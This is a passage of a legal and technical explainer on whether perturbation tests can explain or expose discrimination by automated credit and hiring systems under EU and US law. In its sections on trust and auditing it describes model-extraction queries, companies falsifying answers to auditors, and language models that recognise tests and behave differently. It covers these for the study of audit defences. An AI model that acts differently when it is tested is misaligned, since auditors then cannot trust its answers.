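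Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the act's rules apply to operators of high-risk systems on the market before that date only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the exemption for existing systems encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. The table shows the dates for the main provisions.

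| Provision | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Give a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 4a | Permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Gives a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI | 2 August 2026, but disputable until December 2027 |
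| AI Act Article 10 | Requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit |

The GDPR itself may also change. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, a separate proposal to amend it was still going through the EU's legislative process in July.

### Permission to use sensitive data

The Harvard group wanted companies to be able to collect protected attributes for testing. In Europe, the GDPR generally forbids companies to process special categories of data, but Article 4a of the AI Act now provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original act allowed such processing only for providers of high-risk systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the exception was extended because bias can also come from the organisations that use a system and from systems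 that are not high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the extension creates no duty to look for bias.

Under the exception's strict conditions, a company may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. A simple perturbation test will often fail this condition, because an examiner can run it by changing the ethnicity on invented applications. The exception is more useful for comparing approval rates between groups of real applicants, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Tests for sex or age bias don't need the exception, because sex and age are not special categories of data.

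Other conditions could make the data hard to use as evidence. The company must not let other parties access the data, which seems to rule out passing them to an outside auditor under this exception. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender that finds and fixes a bias against one ethnic group may therefore have to delete the data showing which applicants belonged to that group before rejected applicants consider suing. The lender must keep a record of why it needed the data, but Article 4a does not expressly require it to keep the test results.

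EDRi and its partners object to the exception for the opposite reason. They fear that it will make the use of highly sensitive data routine, and they doubt that replacing names with codes protects people, because advanced AI tools can re-identify them. They are particularly worried about systems that are not high-risk, which face little oversight under the act.

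## Would US notice and audit rules accept the test as an explanation?

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and on 1 January 2027 Colorado and California will start to require explanations in other fields. A perturbation test will rarely satisfy these duties, because a refused applicant is entitled to learn what counted against her, and the test usually shows only that the protected attribute did not. Some US rules deal with testing for bias instead of explanation, but New York City's rule requires a different kind of test.

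### What a refusal letter must contain

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is specific enough.

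A lender with a scoring system has to work out which factors mattered most, and the commentary allows two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the chosen average. The table shows the figures for an applicant who scores 560 when the lender requires 600.

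| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 160 | 200 |
| Payment history | 120 | 170 | 150 |
| Length of employment | 90 | 110 | 95 |
| Existing debt | 200 | 165 | 175 |
| Total | 560 | 605 | 620 |

The main reason is her payment history under the first method and her income under the second, with a shortfall of 50 points in each case. A letter giving either reason would comply, which fits Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's argument that choosing the reasons is more subjective than it looks.

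If changing only this applicant's race leaves her score at 560, the lender still has no reason for the denial to put in the letter. A lender with black-box access could find its reasons by rerunning the system, but it would have to change inputs other than protected attributes. For example, raising her payment history to 170 points would bring her score to 610 and get her approved, whereas raising her length of employment to 110 points would bring it only to 580.

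If changing her race turned the refusal into an approval, race would be a principal reason for the refusal. The commentary does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason, even if it incriminates the lender.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons are not the real ones. According to *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

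The CFPB may have replaced its withdrawn Circular 2022-03. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a company that sells risk management to mortgage lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 on the same subject. However, the circular it describes closely matches the withdrawn one, so the number and date may be mistakes.

The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars, which only interpreted Regulation B. The bureau's 2026 rule ended disparate impact liability under the regulation but did not remove refusal notices, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists among the regulation's topics. A lender that calls its model too complex to explain may no longer face a published agency position against it, but the regulation has no exception for complex models.

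### No race to change

Regulation B also makes the test harder to run. Section 1002.5 bars lenders from asking most applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A typical car loan application therefore has no race field for an examiner to change, and the lender does not know which of its past applicants were black.

How hard the test is to run depends on the attribute and the loan. Lenders may ask for an applicant's age, so an examiner can usually test for age discrimination on real applications. For a mortgage on the applicant's main home, the lender must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor its lending, but it is not allowed to use the answers in its decision. The answers are therefore more useful for comparing approval rates than for rerunning applications.

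Some lenders to small businesses must also collect data on the owners' race and ethnicity. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed that requirement and removed the reasons for refusals from the data. A regulator could therefore learn from the data a business owner's race and that a lender refused her, but not the reason.

Regulation B's self-test exception lets a lender ask for protected information to check its own compliance. Under section 1002.15, applicants and agencies generally cannot use the results against the lender, provided it corrects any likely violation it finds. But this protection covers only tests that create information the lender could not get from its loan files. Sending testers to a branch qualifies, for example, but analysing past loans does not. A perturbation test has features of both, because it uses applications from the files but produces scores that are not in them.

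The lender loses the protection if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to an applicant or uses them in its defence. A lender's lawyers would probably advise against writing "we would also have refused you if you were white" in a refusal letter, because that could expose the rest of its test results, including any that were less favourable.

### Colorado's new act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, although many insurers and health care providers are exempt from most of it. It replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new act omits the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's analysis, *Colorado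 repeals and replaces landmark AI act*.

The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome. If the outcome is adverse, the company that used the system must send the person three things within 30 days:

- a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
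- an explanation of her rights to correct her data and to ask for a human review

The act does not expressly require the company to give its reasons, but a perturbation test would not satisfy even this modest list. An applicant who knows that changing her race leaves the score at 560 still does not know whether the score decided her case or was one of several things a manager considered.

Colorado's legislature left the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), goes further than the act by requiring the company to describe the principal reasons for the adverse outcome "with specificity". "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but citing internal standards would not. A company that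 cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law.

That is hard to reconcile with treating a yes-or-no answer about race as a sufficient explanation. The company could find the reasons by rerunning the application with each input changed in turn, so this does not mean it must publish its model.

The disclosures required by the draft would also reveal some proxies that a test of the race field misses. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because its system inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location. The employer must state in its letter that the decision rested on this inference and name the data behind it. Likewise, an applicant who lost 15 points for her postcode might learn that her location counted against her, and would then know what to investigate.

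A company could still add a test result to the required notice, though not substitute it for the notice, because the draft allows additional information that helps the person understand the decision. But the letter must not be misleading, so it would be risky to tell someone who lost points for living in a mostly black neighbourhood that "your race made no difference".

Under the act, lenders can combine the two notices by sending a federal refusal letter that also meets Colorado's requirements. The August draft would accept a federal letter that adds the information about the system and the applicant's rights and arrives within 30 days of the decision. The reasons in the letter would then be those that Regulation B requires.

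### Human review and reruns

A person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available evidence and not simply defer to the system. She must have the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, though the company need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

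A perturbation test can't serve as this review. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the reviewer must give reasons that address the evidence in the particular case, and the system may not assist in the review. But if the applicant corrects her data, the draft requires the company to rerun the decision process with the corrected data and send her the result. A company that can rerun an application with a corrected income could also rerun it with a different sex or age, if the system uses those inputs.

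The act's record-keeping rule is less helpful. For at least three years after a decision, companies must keep records that demonstrate compliance. These records "may include" version identifiers and logs of changes, but the act does not expressly require companies to keep the working copy of the model needed for a rerun.

Companies may withhold trade secrets from the notice, but must tell the person that they have done so. The act does not set out a procedure like the EU's for reviewing what a company withholds. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person who thinks the notice is inadequate cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation that he thinks it can fix.

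### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least another year to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

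One of the disputes closely resembles the argument about but-for causes. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection would be fair if the presumption were a definition of causation, but companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. Companies are also much better placed than applicants to know what the reviewer did.

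A perturbation test of the software cannot resolve this dispute. The relevant experiment is to change the software's recommendation and check whether the reviewer still makes the same decision. An employer could run it on a sample of cases by showing the recommendation to some reviewers and withholding it from others.

### Dividing the fault

The test may be more useful in Colorado as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The act confirms that both the developer of a system and the company that uses it can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and requires courts to decide how much of the fault belongs to each. The developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the company used it in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination,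 but a developer that has met its documentation duties may do so for uses it did not provide for.

Suppose an employer buys screening software and switches on an optional feature that favours applicants with unbroken careers. An examiner runs the same applications with the feature off and on, changing only the applicant's sex each time. If changing the sex changes decisions only when the feature is on, the feature is the likely cause. That points to the employer if the employer built the feature, but the developer may share the fault if it supplied the feature and advertised it for hiring. The examiner can find the faulty setting with only black-box access, but needs the contract and the sales material to establish who was responsible for it.

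A good notice does not protect either company from such a lawsuit. Under the act, neither complying with its requirements nor having software make the decision is a defence to a claim under another law.

### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's act could still cover the same system.

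On request, a business must explain the system's purpose, how the system processed the person's information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. An unchanged result in a perturbation test covers very little of this.

The test could still help an employer qualify for an exception. Businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this requirement does not apply to a hiring tool that an employer uses solely to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer could offer perturbation tests as part of its evidence that the tool does not discriminate, but it would also need group statistics, because California's employment law covers disparate impact.

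### New York City's selection ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that they will use the tool, but they do not have to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected.

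The city's rules specify the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

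The ratio and the perturbation test can give opposite results. If an employer used the earlier postcode deduction and selected 41% of group B and 44.5% of group A, group B's ratio would be 0.92, although changing the recorded group would never change a decision. If the employer instead selected 30% of each group, choosing at random in one and on merit in the other, both ratios would be 1, although changing an applicant's recorded group could change the decision.

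Auditors normally use data on real candidates, but the rules allow test data when there are too few candidates. An auditor could then use matched pairs of CVs and calculate the ratio from the results, but the ratio would leave out much of what the pairs show. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's results give a ratio of 0.98, which looks nearly perfect, although its decisions differed between the two CVs in 5.8% of the pairs.

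Evidence on compliance is discouraging. In a 2024 study, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

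### Testing as evidence in California

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, come closest to giving the perturbation test a legal role. When someone claims that an automated system discriminated, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the claim and to any defence. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. The regulations do not require employers to test their systems or explain individual decisions.

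The regulations do not prescribe a method, so a perturbation test should qualify. Its weight would depend on details such as which applications were tested and on which version of the software. Rerunning thousands of real applications on the current version would produce useful evidence, unlike trying ten invented CVs on last year's. The regulations also cover proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected one, so an employer accused of penalising applicants for their postcode would gain little from a test that changed only the race field.

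The results can also hurt an employer that keeps using the software after finding that changing only the protected attribute changes some decisions. Skipping the test is risky too, because a claimant can point to the lack of testing.

| Rule | What it requires | Does a perturbation test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Only if the protected attribute was one of the reasons |
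| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A description of the decision and the system's role; the August draft rules add principal reasons | No, but the company may include the result |
| California's privacy rules | On request, how the system processed the person's data and how the business used the output | No, though it may support an exception for hiring tools |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly audit comparing selection or scoring rates between groups | No |
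| California's employment regulations | No explanation or test, but testing counts as evidence | Yes, as evidence for either side |

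## Does the test keep trade secrets safe, and can its result be trusted?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues count secrecy among the test's main advantages, because a company can explain a decision "without revealing the internal contents of the system". This holds for a small test on one applicant, but a large number of answers can reveal how the model works. Secrecy also means that the examiner has to trust that the answers come from the model that made the decision.

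### What the answers reveal

Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of three inputs: income, years in the current job and group. An outsider who knows this, but not the weights, submits four applications.

| Income | Years in job | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5 | A | 600 |
| $41,000 | 5 | A | 603 |
| $40,000 | 6 | A | 606 |
| $40,000 | 5 | B | 585 |

Another $1,000 of income adds 3 points, another year in the job adds 6, and belonging to group B subtracts 15. In the first application, income therefore contributes 120 points and time in the job 30, which leaves a constant of 450. The outsider can now calculate any applicant's score. A linear score with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it.

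Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this also works for logistic regression, which converts such a sum into a probability. They trained models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, then copied them using only queries. Copying a logistic regression trained on census data took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. Copying a decision tree trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. If a service returns only the decision and hides the probability, the attack still works but is slower, needing up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

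Withholding explanations doesn't stop attackers from copying a model. In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that use tables of data, as credit models do. On data with continuous features, their attack used only predictions, yet its copies matched the originals 7 percentage points more often than those of an earlier attack that also used explanations. However, their attacker knew what type of model to copy and had some realistic inputs to start from.

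A counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed can reveal much more than a perturbation test. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single such explanation can expose an entire linear model. If the explanation gives the approved application nearest to the refused one in straight-line distance, the line between the two is perpendicular to the boundary between refusal and approval. The line's direction gives the relative weights of all the inputs, and its end point gives the cut-off. Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance by adding up the changes to the separate inputs. This is safer, because with measures of this type an attacker may need one more explanation than there are inputs.

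A perturbation test on one applicant would use only the first and last rows of the table. It reveals her two scores and the 15-point deduction, but not the weight of income or years in the job. Because the deduction is in dispute, the lender has a weak case for keeping it from the court. Repeating the test on a deterministic model reveals nothing more. A court could also order the lender to report only the two decisions, but this would hide a deduction that didn't change the outcome.

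Large audits are riskier. An audit of 4,700 matched pairs, about the number needed to detect a one-point gap in a language model's hiring decisions, produces 9,400 answers, more than six times as many as Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy the census model. A language model is far harder to copy, but a simple scoring model could be at risk.

US trade secret law also treats small and large numbers of queries differently. The federal statute permits reverse engineering. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes could be misappropriation, although anyone could lawfully request a single quote.

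### What the examiner has to trust

An examiner who sees only outputs has to trust that the company is running the model that made the decision, that the stored application is complete, and that the system answers as it would in normal use. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede part of this when they write that AI systems can store their inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, "although transparency may be required to verify ...".

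Rerunning the original application unchanged partly checks whether the test uses the right model and a complete input. A matching score suggests that it does, but a matching decision is much weaker evidence. If a lender refuses 60% of applicants, an unrelated model with the same refusal rate will match a given refusal 60% of the time.

The other half of the test is harder to check because nobody submitted the application with the changed attribute, so there is no old score to compare with the new one. An examiner can look for real applicants from the other group with nearly the same details, but may not find any.

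A system can behave differently when tested, either because the company arranges it or because the system recognises the test, as some language models do. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of a company anticipating scrutiny. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted what it found.

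A few false answers can change an audit's result. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates using 200 applicants from each of two groups. Each false answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one point. In a test of a single applicant, one false answer is enough to change the result.

The auditor can check for falsified answers by including some applications whose true answers she already knows. But if the company alters only two answers in 400, even 100 such checks would catch it only about 40% of the time. Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of applications, from which the auditor retrieves only some of the answers. Encryption hides her selection from the company, so it has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap.

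### Who should run the test

The company can run the test most easily, but outsiders have the least reason to trust a result the company produces itself. The company may also lack part of the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a business using another company's model typically holds the logs and prompts but not the weights. An employer that rents screening software would therefore need the supplier's help to rerun an old version.

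A regulator can combine queries with legal powers to demand records. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, authorities will be able to obtain a high-risk system's source code only if testing based on the provider's data and documents has proved insufficient and they need the code to assess compliance. The act therefore follows part of the 2017 argument by requiring testing first, but it lets authorities go further.

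In a US federal lawsuit, the claimant can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34. The company can ask for a protective order restricting who may see its trade secrets and how they may use them. Such an order could let the claimant's expert run an agreed number of queries on the company's premises and take away only the results. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In the EU, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a company can give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority.

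Protective orders address much of the concern about secrecy, but they have drawbacks. If only the lawyers and experts can see the material, the applicant may never learn how the model scored her. If the results stay sealed, the next applicant has to start again. And a claimant usually gets access only after a judge finds her complaint plausible, which is difficult to show when the company holds the evidence she needs.

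| Who runs the test | Access they can get | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The full system, unless a supplier controls the model | Outsiders can't check the result, and lawyers may keep a bad one confidential |
| A regulator | Queries, records and sometimes the code | Needs legal authority, staff and a reason to investigate |
| A court-appointed expert | Whatever the judge orders | Available only once a lawsuit is under way |
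| The claimant's expert | Her own application and the stored model | The complaint must first survive; a protective order limits use of the results |
| An outside researcher | The public website or interface | Terms of service, false-statement laws and no access to real applications |

### Testing without permission

An outside researcher doesn't need the company's cooperation, so the company has less chance to prepare for the test. But a researcher who invents applicants will often break a website's terms of service. For years it was unclear whether that was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a federal offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access.

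In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), two computer scientists wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job advertisements on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. They argued that prosecuting them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would violate their right to free speech. A federal judge in Washington did not need to decide that question, because he ruled that their plan would not violate the Act, which does not make it a crime merely to break a public website's terms of service.

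The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of their terms. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

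Testing lenders this way is legally riskier, because knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision is a separate crime. A researcher can compare how a bank responds to enquiries, but should not submit invented loan applications without the bank's permission.

Outsiders also don't know who applies. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor without the company's data can get a biased estimate of how fair a system is. That matters less for a single claimant, because their own application is the right input to test. A group of users could also pool their results, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats such a group as a possible auditor, alongside regulators and consulting firms.

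### The Houston teachers

A court case from the same year as the Harvard paper involved a system that nobody affected could run. In 2011 Houston's school district licensed software from the SAS Institute that rated teachers by comparing their students' test results with the statewide average, according to Courthouse News. The district used the ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company kept the algorithm secret from both the teachers and the district, American School & University reports.

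Six teachers and their union sued the Houston school district in 2014, arguing that teachers could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal if they could not check the score behind it. The district replied that it had given teachers general explanations and that the score was only one factor. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the judge let the procedural due process claim go to trial but did not order SAS to publish its algorithm. He reasoned that if a public employer's secret method denies people due process, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it, which leaves the trade secret intact.

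The case settled later that year. In a press release, the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

The teachers wanted to know whether their scores were correct, and a perturbation test would not have answered that. Rerunning the software with a teacher's race changed would not reveal a data-entry mistake or a faulty formula. Even a simple recalculation was difficult, because the district had told teachers that correcting one person's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

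The ruling does not cover private lenders or employers, because constitutional due process binds only public bodies. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that secrecy makes private companies' algorithms resistant to discovery and scrutiny, and proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that the company tested a different model from the one it uses.

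### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside systems. It distinguishes white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal calculations, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

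Several of their arguments apply to discrimination tests. An auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether the model or a filter placed before it rejected an applicant. Her results depend on which inputs she chose. A developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. And when the test finds a problem, she learns little about the cause.

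Much of the paper, however, is about searching for rare or dangerous behaviour in large models, where the auditor doesn't know which input will trigger it. An examiner with a refused application already has the input and knows which attribute to change. The objection is therefore stronger against a company that claims its whole system is fair than against a claimant who has found that changing the attribute reverses the decision in her own case.

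In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes less of the company's technology. They don't settle when an auditor needs more access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained more than 3,000 small classifiers, then trained other networks to audit them with different numbers of queries and levels of access. For estimating the gap between two groups' average results, extra queries usually helped more than access to the classifiers' internals. That makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

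The result was very different when the auditor had to detect dishonest answers, in which the developer returned the model's response to another input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing two of its internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05. The classifiers had only five inputs and used artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. An examiner with records of real decisions would also start with more information than these auditors had.

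These findings support the Harvard group on measurement and Casper and colleagues on trust. Black-box access is enough to see whether changing race changes a decision if both sides accept that the system's answers are genuine. If they don't, more queries of the same kind may not settle the dispute. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly concludes that an auditor needs independent knowledge of what plausible answers look like to detect manipulation.

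*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns, though, that access is not the same as usable evidence, and tests whether audit reports rely on internal evidence that belongs to the wrong case. Deeper access also need not mean publishing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality duties like those that bind financial auditors. A company's interest in secrecy is therefore a reason to control the examiner's access, but usually not to limit her to inputs and outputs.

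### Proving which model answered

Cryptography offers another way to check an answer while keeping the model secret, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its model that it can't later match to a different model. The company then attaches to each output a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds without learning the model's weights.

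This could fix the weakest part of a perturbation test. If the lender's refusal letter included the model's fingerprint, then in a later dispute the lender would have to provide two proofs against that fingerprint, one for the original application and one for the version with the race changed. Together, the proofs would show that the same model produced both the refusal and the other answer. The lender could keep both scores private by proving only whether the two decisions matched.

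Producing the proofs takes much longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that took less than a tenth of a second to generate. Xia and colleagues list a range of computing demands, which are not directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

| System | Model | Reported cost of a proof |
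|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per response |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Just over 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

*Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and concluded that they took too much computation to use with the largest models. The Attestable figure suggests that they are becoming practical for medium-sized ones. Proving time also matters much less in a lawsuit than in everyday use, because a company that answers millions of requests can't spend 13 minutes proving each answer but can easily spend half an hour on two disputed ones.

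For simple credit models, the proofs already take little computing time. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) used real US mortgage data and a four-input model to prove the size of the gap in approvals between two groups. It covered 32,768 applications in 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. *FairProof* (2024) produces fairness certificates for individual cases, using small neural networks trained on credit data. Its proofs take minutes to generate and seconds to check.

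Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The company runs the model inside a protected part of a chip, and the chip certifies which software ran. Uddin and colleagues point out that the examiner must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and that researchers have broken such protections, for example with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's version.

Neither method can show that the input was true or complete. If a recruiter recorded a biased rating, or the company left a field out of the stored application, the proof will still be valid even though the calculation used bad data. The company also has to publish the model's fingerprint before the dispute. If it first publishes one after an applicant complains, it can prove which model it is testing, but not that the same model rejected her.

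## What is left to explain once influence has been shown?

Suppose both sides accept that the system's answers are genuine, and changing only the applicant's race turns her refusal into an approval. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that the company may then want to find "the next level of cause", such as bad training data or a bad algorithm, but that the law does not need it. They add that explanations take time and money to produce, so society demands one only if somebody can act on it, usually by assigning blame or compensating a victim. By that standard, the next level of cause matters whenever a court's decision depends on it.

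Liability for a single decision often doesn't require an explanation of how the decision was reached. Under US product liability law, for example, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. US claims of intentional discrimination are harder because they require proof of intent. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* dismissed such a claim because Mobley gave no specific facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that Mobley may ask to restore the claim if evidence of intent emerges during discovery.

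### The later stages of a case

One job applicant ran a perturbation test with her own application. HR Dive reports that the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup, an online teaching company, rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later, she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

That result suggested that her age mattered. The EEOC went further and alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Anyone who knows the rule can identify the other people it affected, more than 200 by the EEOC's count, and see that it treated women in their late fifties worse than men of the same age.

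The company denied the allegations but settled for $365,000 in 2023. The settlement barred it from asking for a date of birth before offering a job, or otherwise screening by age, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A rule like the one the EEOC described can't work without the date of birth, but a model that had learned to estimate age from graduation dates could still screen by age. A court that doesn't know the cause could therefore order the wrong remedy.

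Title VII allows punitive damages only if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to the claimant's legal rights. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the employer must at least have seen a risk that it was breaking federal law. A flip does not show whether the employer saw that risk.

In a disparate impact case, the claimant may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes such an alternative as a method that the employer could find without undue hardship and that would serve the same goal with less harm. The straightforward ways to find one start from the trained model or a large part of its training data. Changing an applicant's race in the existing model's input doesn't show whether such an alternative exists.

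It is also unclear how closely the alternative must match the original's performance, which *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) identifies as the central question. Sceptics add that a company could search forever, because one more attempt might always find a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore proposes a procedure for showing that a company has searched enough. Sometimes the parties settle without making a diagnosis. The insurer Allstate, for example, denied claims of discrimination but agreed in a settlement to introduce a new pricing algorithm, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

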